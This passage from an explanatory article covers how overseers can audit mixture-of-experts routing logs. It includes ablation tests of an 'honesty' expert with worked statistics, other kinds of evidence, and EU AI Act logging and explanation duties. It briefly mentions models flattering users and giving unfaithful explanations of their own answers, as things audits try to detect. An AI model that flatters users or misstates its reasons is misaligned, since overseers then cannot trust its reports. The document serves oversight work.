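This expert mostly pushes towards "drop it" whatever the facts are, so "pessimism" would be a better label. The average push is 0.6 when the café loses money and 0.5 when it makes money, a difference of only 0.1, while the user's hopes make a difference of 0.2. An honesty expert would have positive numbers in the first two rows and negative numbers in the last two. A tester who used only the first prompt would wrongly conclude that this expert supports honesty over kindness.

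Swapping the numbers also tests whether the model can compare them. So the tester should ask separately which figure is larger, as Ji did with the workshops, and check that the model still answers correctly with the expert removed. The same design should then work for other topics, such as a friend's novel or a medical result, and for several wordings of each.

The published scenarios would need some adaptation to study honesty, which isn't one of Schwartz's 19 values. The closest is perhaps dependability, but it belongs to the same group as caring, so the sampling method would never have set the two against each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that their method would work with any well-defined list of values.

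Someone also has to decide which value an answer expresses. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, GPT-4o-mini rated this on a scale from 1 to 6, and its ratings correlated at 0.48 with human readers' ratings across 3,060 comparisons. This correlation is too weak to settle individual cases. Using prompts that call for a clear verdict, such as "open the café" or "don't", is safer, as is instructing the model to take a side in a few sentences, as they did.

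### An example audit

Suppose an auditor examines 100 flagged answers, in all of which the "honesty" expert had a high weight. Removing that expert changes the verdict in 12 answers, and removing a matched random expert changes it in 9. The difference is 3 percentage points. If the two samples are independent, its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to 11.5 points, so the honesty expert may matter no more than any other.

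The auditor could collect more data. With 1,000 answers in each sample and the same rates, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points and the interval runs from 0.3 to 5.7. This would count as statistically significant. (To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, the auditor would need about 1,600 answers in each sample.)

The effect is still small. Removing the honesty expert changed the verdict in 120 of the 1,000 answers, and removing a random expert would have changed about 90. The honesty expert therefore accounts for only about 3 answers in 100, although every log showed a high weight on it. Some of the other 880 answers may have depended on the honesty expert together with other experts, but the auditor would have to remove several at once to find out.

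In practice, an auditor would probably test both removals on the same 100 answers, so the samples wouldn't be independent. Some answers are close calls and change whichever expert the auditor removes. If 8 answers change in both tests, then 4 change only without the honesty expert and 1 changes only without the random one. The standard error falls to about 2.2 points. But the comparison depends on only five answers, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 more than a third of the time.

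A bigger sample of answers also doesn't help if the auditor tries only one random expert. If 20 matched experts change between 4 and 15 answers each, then changing 12 is unremarkable, and it would still be unremarkable with a million answers at the same rates.

The audit so far tests the expert, not the routing weight. To test the weight, the auditor should also remove the honesty expert from answers where it ran with a low weight. If that changes 11 verdicts in 100, a high weight hardly helps to identify the answers that depended on the expert.

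Based on these figures, the auditor could report that removing the honesty expert changed about 3 more verdicts per 100 than removing a comparable expert, but not that honesty explains the flagged answers. Even the smaller claim isn't evidence about honesty until the expert has passed a test like the one with the café.

### What logs are good for

An overseer can use a routing log to **choose cases for review** without knowing what caused the answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers flatter the user, and 40 of those 100 are among the 500 answers with the highest weight on a certain expert. Reviewers who start with those 500 will find flattery in 8% of them, compared with about 1% in a random sample. This works whether the expert causes flattery or just tends to run on questions that attract it.

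The reviewers would still miss 60 of the 100 flattering answers, so they should also check a random sample of the rest. A log without warning signs doesn't show that an answer is acceptable, because *RASET* found that a model's safety behaviour can change while its routing stays nearly the same.

Logs can also help **detect that a model has changed**. An overseer could send the same prompts every week and compare how often each expert runs. If the routing shifts by more than it does between repeated runs on the same day, the developer may have updated the model, its instructions or the software. The overseer would then know to repeat other tests, since the shift doesn't show whether the change is for the worse. Unchanged routing is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a developer can retrain an expert in the last layer without affecting any router. If the overseer has access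 to the model's files, comparing checksums (short codes computed from the files' contents) is a better test.

Developers already use routing logs to reproduce a run by forcing the model to use the recorded experts. If a user disputes an answer and the run's other settings were also recorded, this can help an investigator recreate the conditions and start testing what the answer depended on.

### Other kinds of evidence

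An overseer who wants to know whether a model's answers depend on honesty often does not need to know which expert is responsible. **Behavioural tests** change the prompt and record how the answer changes. They measure the outcome the overseer cares about, and outsiders can run them because they usually require only the ability to send prompts to the model. The nursing-job experiment by Matton and colleagues was one such test.

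The same approach can strengthen or weaken a value's influence by telling the model how much that value should count. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told Llama-3.1-8B which two relevant values mattered most to a user, and which mattered less. The rank correlation between the user's priorities and the values in the advice rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Human readers confirmed a small, selective effect. They rated the targeted values 0.19 points higher on the six-point scale, while their ratings of other values hardly changed.

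Changing the model's internal activations had a similar effect on the advice, with a correlation of 0.34, but did more damage to its reasoning. An automatic judge gave the unmodified model an average of 4.0 out of 5 for logic, compared with 3.8 after the instructions and 3.5 after the internal change. Removing an expert could also damage the reasoning, so a tester should score the reasoning of the altered answers as well as their verdicts. Human readers should score some of them too, because they gave the most heavily modified model they saw 3.9, while the judge gave it 3.4.

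Trhlik and colleagues found that models' preferences can shift with the writing task, so behavioural results may not carry over to other settings. A model may also recognise that a test is artificial. And telling a model to care less about honesty measures how it responds to that instruction, which may differ from how much honesty influenced the original answer.

**Activation probes** need access to the model's internals, and they mainly show what information is present, not whether the model uses it. They can still be a good guide to where to intervene, and Xueqi Ma and colleagues used them this way to find honesty heads. Much like a routing label, a probe suggests a component to test, and the evidence that the component matters comes from intervening on it.

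**The model's own stated reasons** are the easiest evidence to collect, and an overseer can ask the model to give them in terms of values. But they can be wrong, as GPT-3.5's were in the nursing-job experiment. Freedman and Toni found a 61% success rate, much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four attributes, but many explanations were still wrong.

These studies measure different things, so they don't establish a ranking of the methods, but the methods can be used together. If the model's stated reason for being blunt is that the café would lose money, an overseer can swap the figures and see whether the verdict changes. If the verdict changes and the overseer needs to know how the model produced it, the log and the probes can help the overseer decide which components to remove first.

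### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs and gives some people a right to an explanation. These are separate duties, and a routing log does not automatically satisfy either.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of Article 12 of the Act, which requires a "high-risk" system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. The records for those systems must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't mention routing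 weights or anything else inside a model.

The provider, usually the developer, must keep these logs for at least six months if it controls them, according to Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A guide from the software company Flux Point Studios gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system.

Articles 13 and 14 come closer to requiring explanation. A provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. Where relevant, the system's instructions must describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A log entry reading "honesty: 0.8" could make that tendency worse if nobody has tested the label. A provider that chooses to log routing weights would therefore do well to document what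 they don't show.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

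A chatbot that comments on someone's café plans wouldn't normally be a high-risk system. But if a bank used the same model to assess whether the café's owner could afford a personal loan, and refused the loan, the duty to keep logs would require a record of the system's operation. The duty to explain would require the bank to tell the applicant what part the model played and the main factors in the decision, such as irregular income. "Expert 12 had a weight of 0.8" wouldn't help the applicant. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the explanation named the wrong factor, the applicant would dispute something that hadn't led to the refusal.

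Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Records, transparency and human oversight (Articles 12–14) and keeping logs (Article 19), for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit and employment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
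| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date, which applies to Article 86. The July regulation left dates unchanged unless it specifically amended them, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027. I infer from these two provisions that the right probably has little practical effect before then, but a court could read them differently.

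Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Technical standards are also late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore have no finished European standard for what a log should contain.

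Outside auditors in the United States may soon face these questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

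An overseer who hires an auditor should also establish what the auditor may do. With only the logs, an auditor could test labels and look for unusual cases. To find out whether a particular answer depended on an "honesty" expert, the auditor would need permission to run the model with that expert removed.
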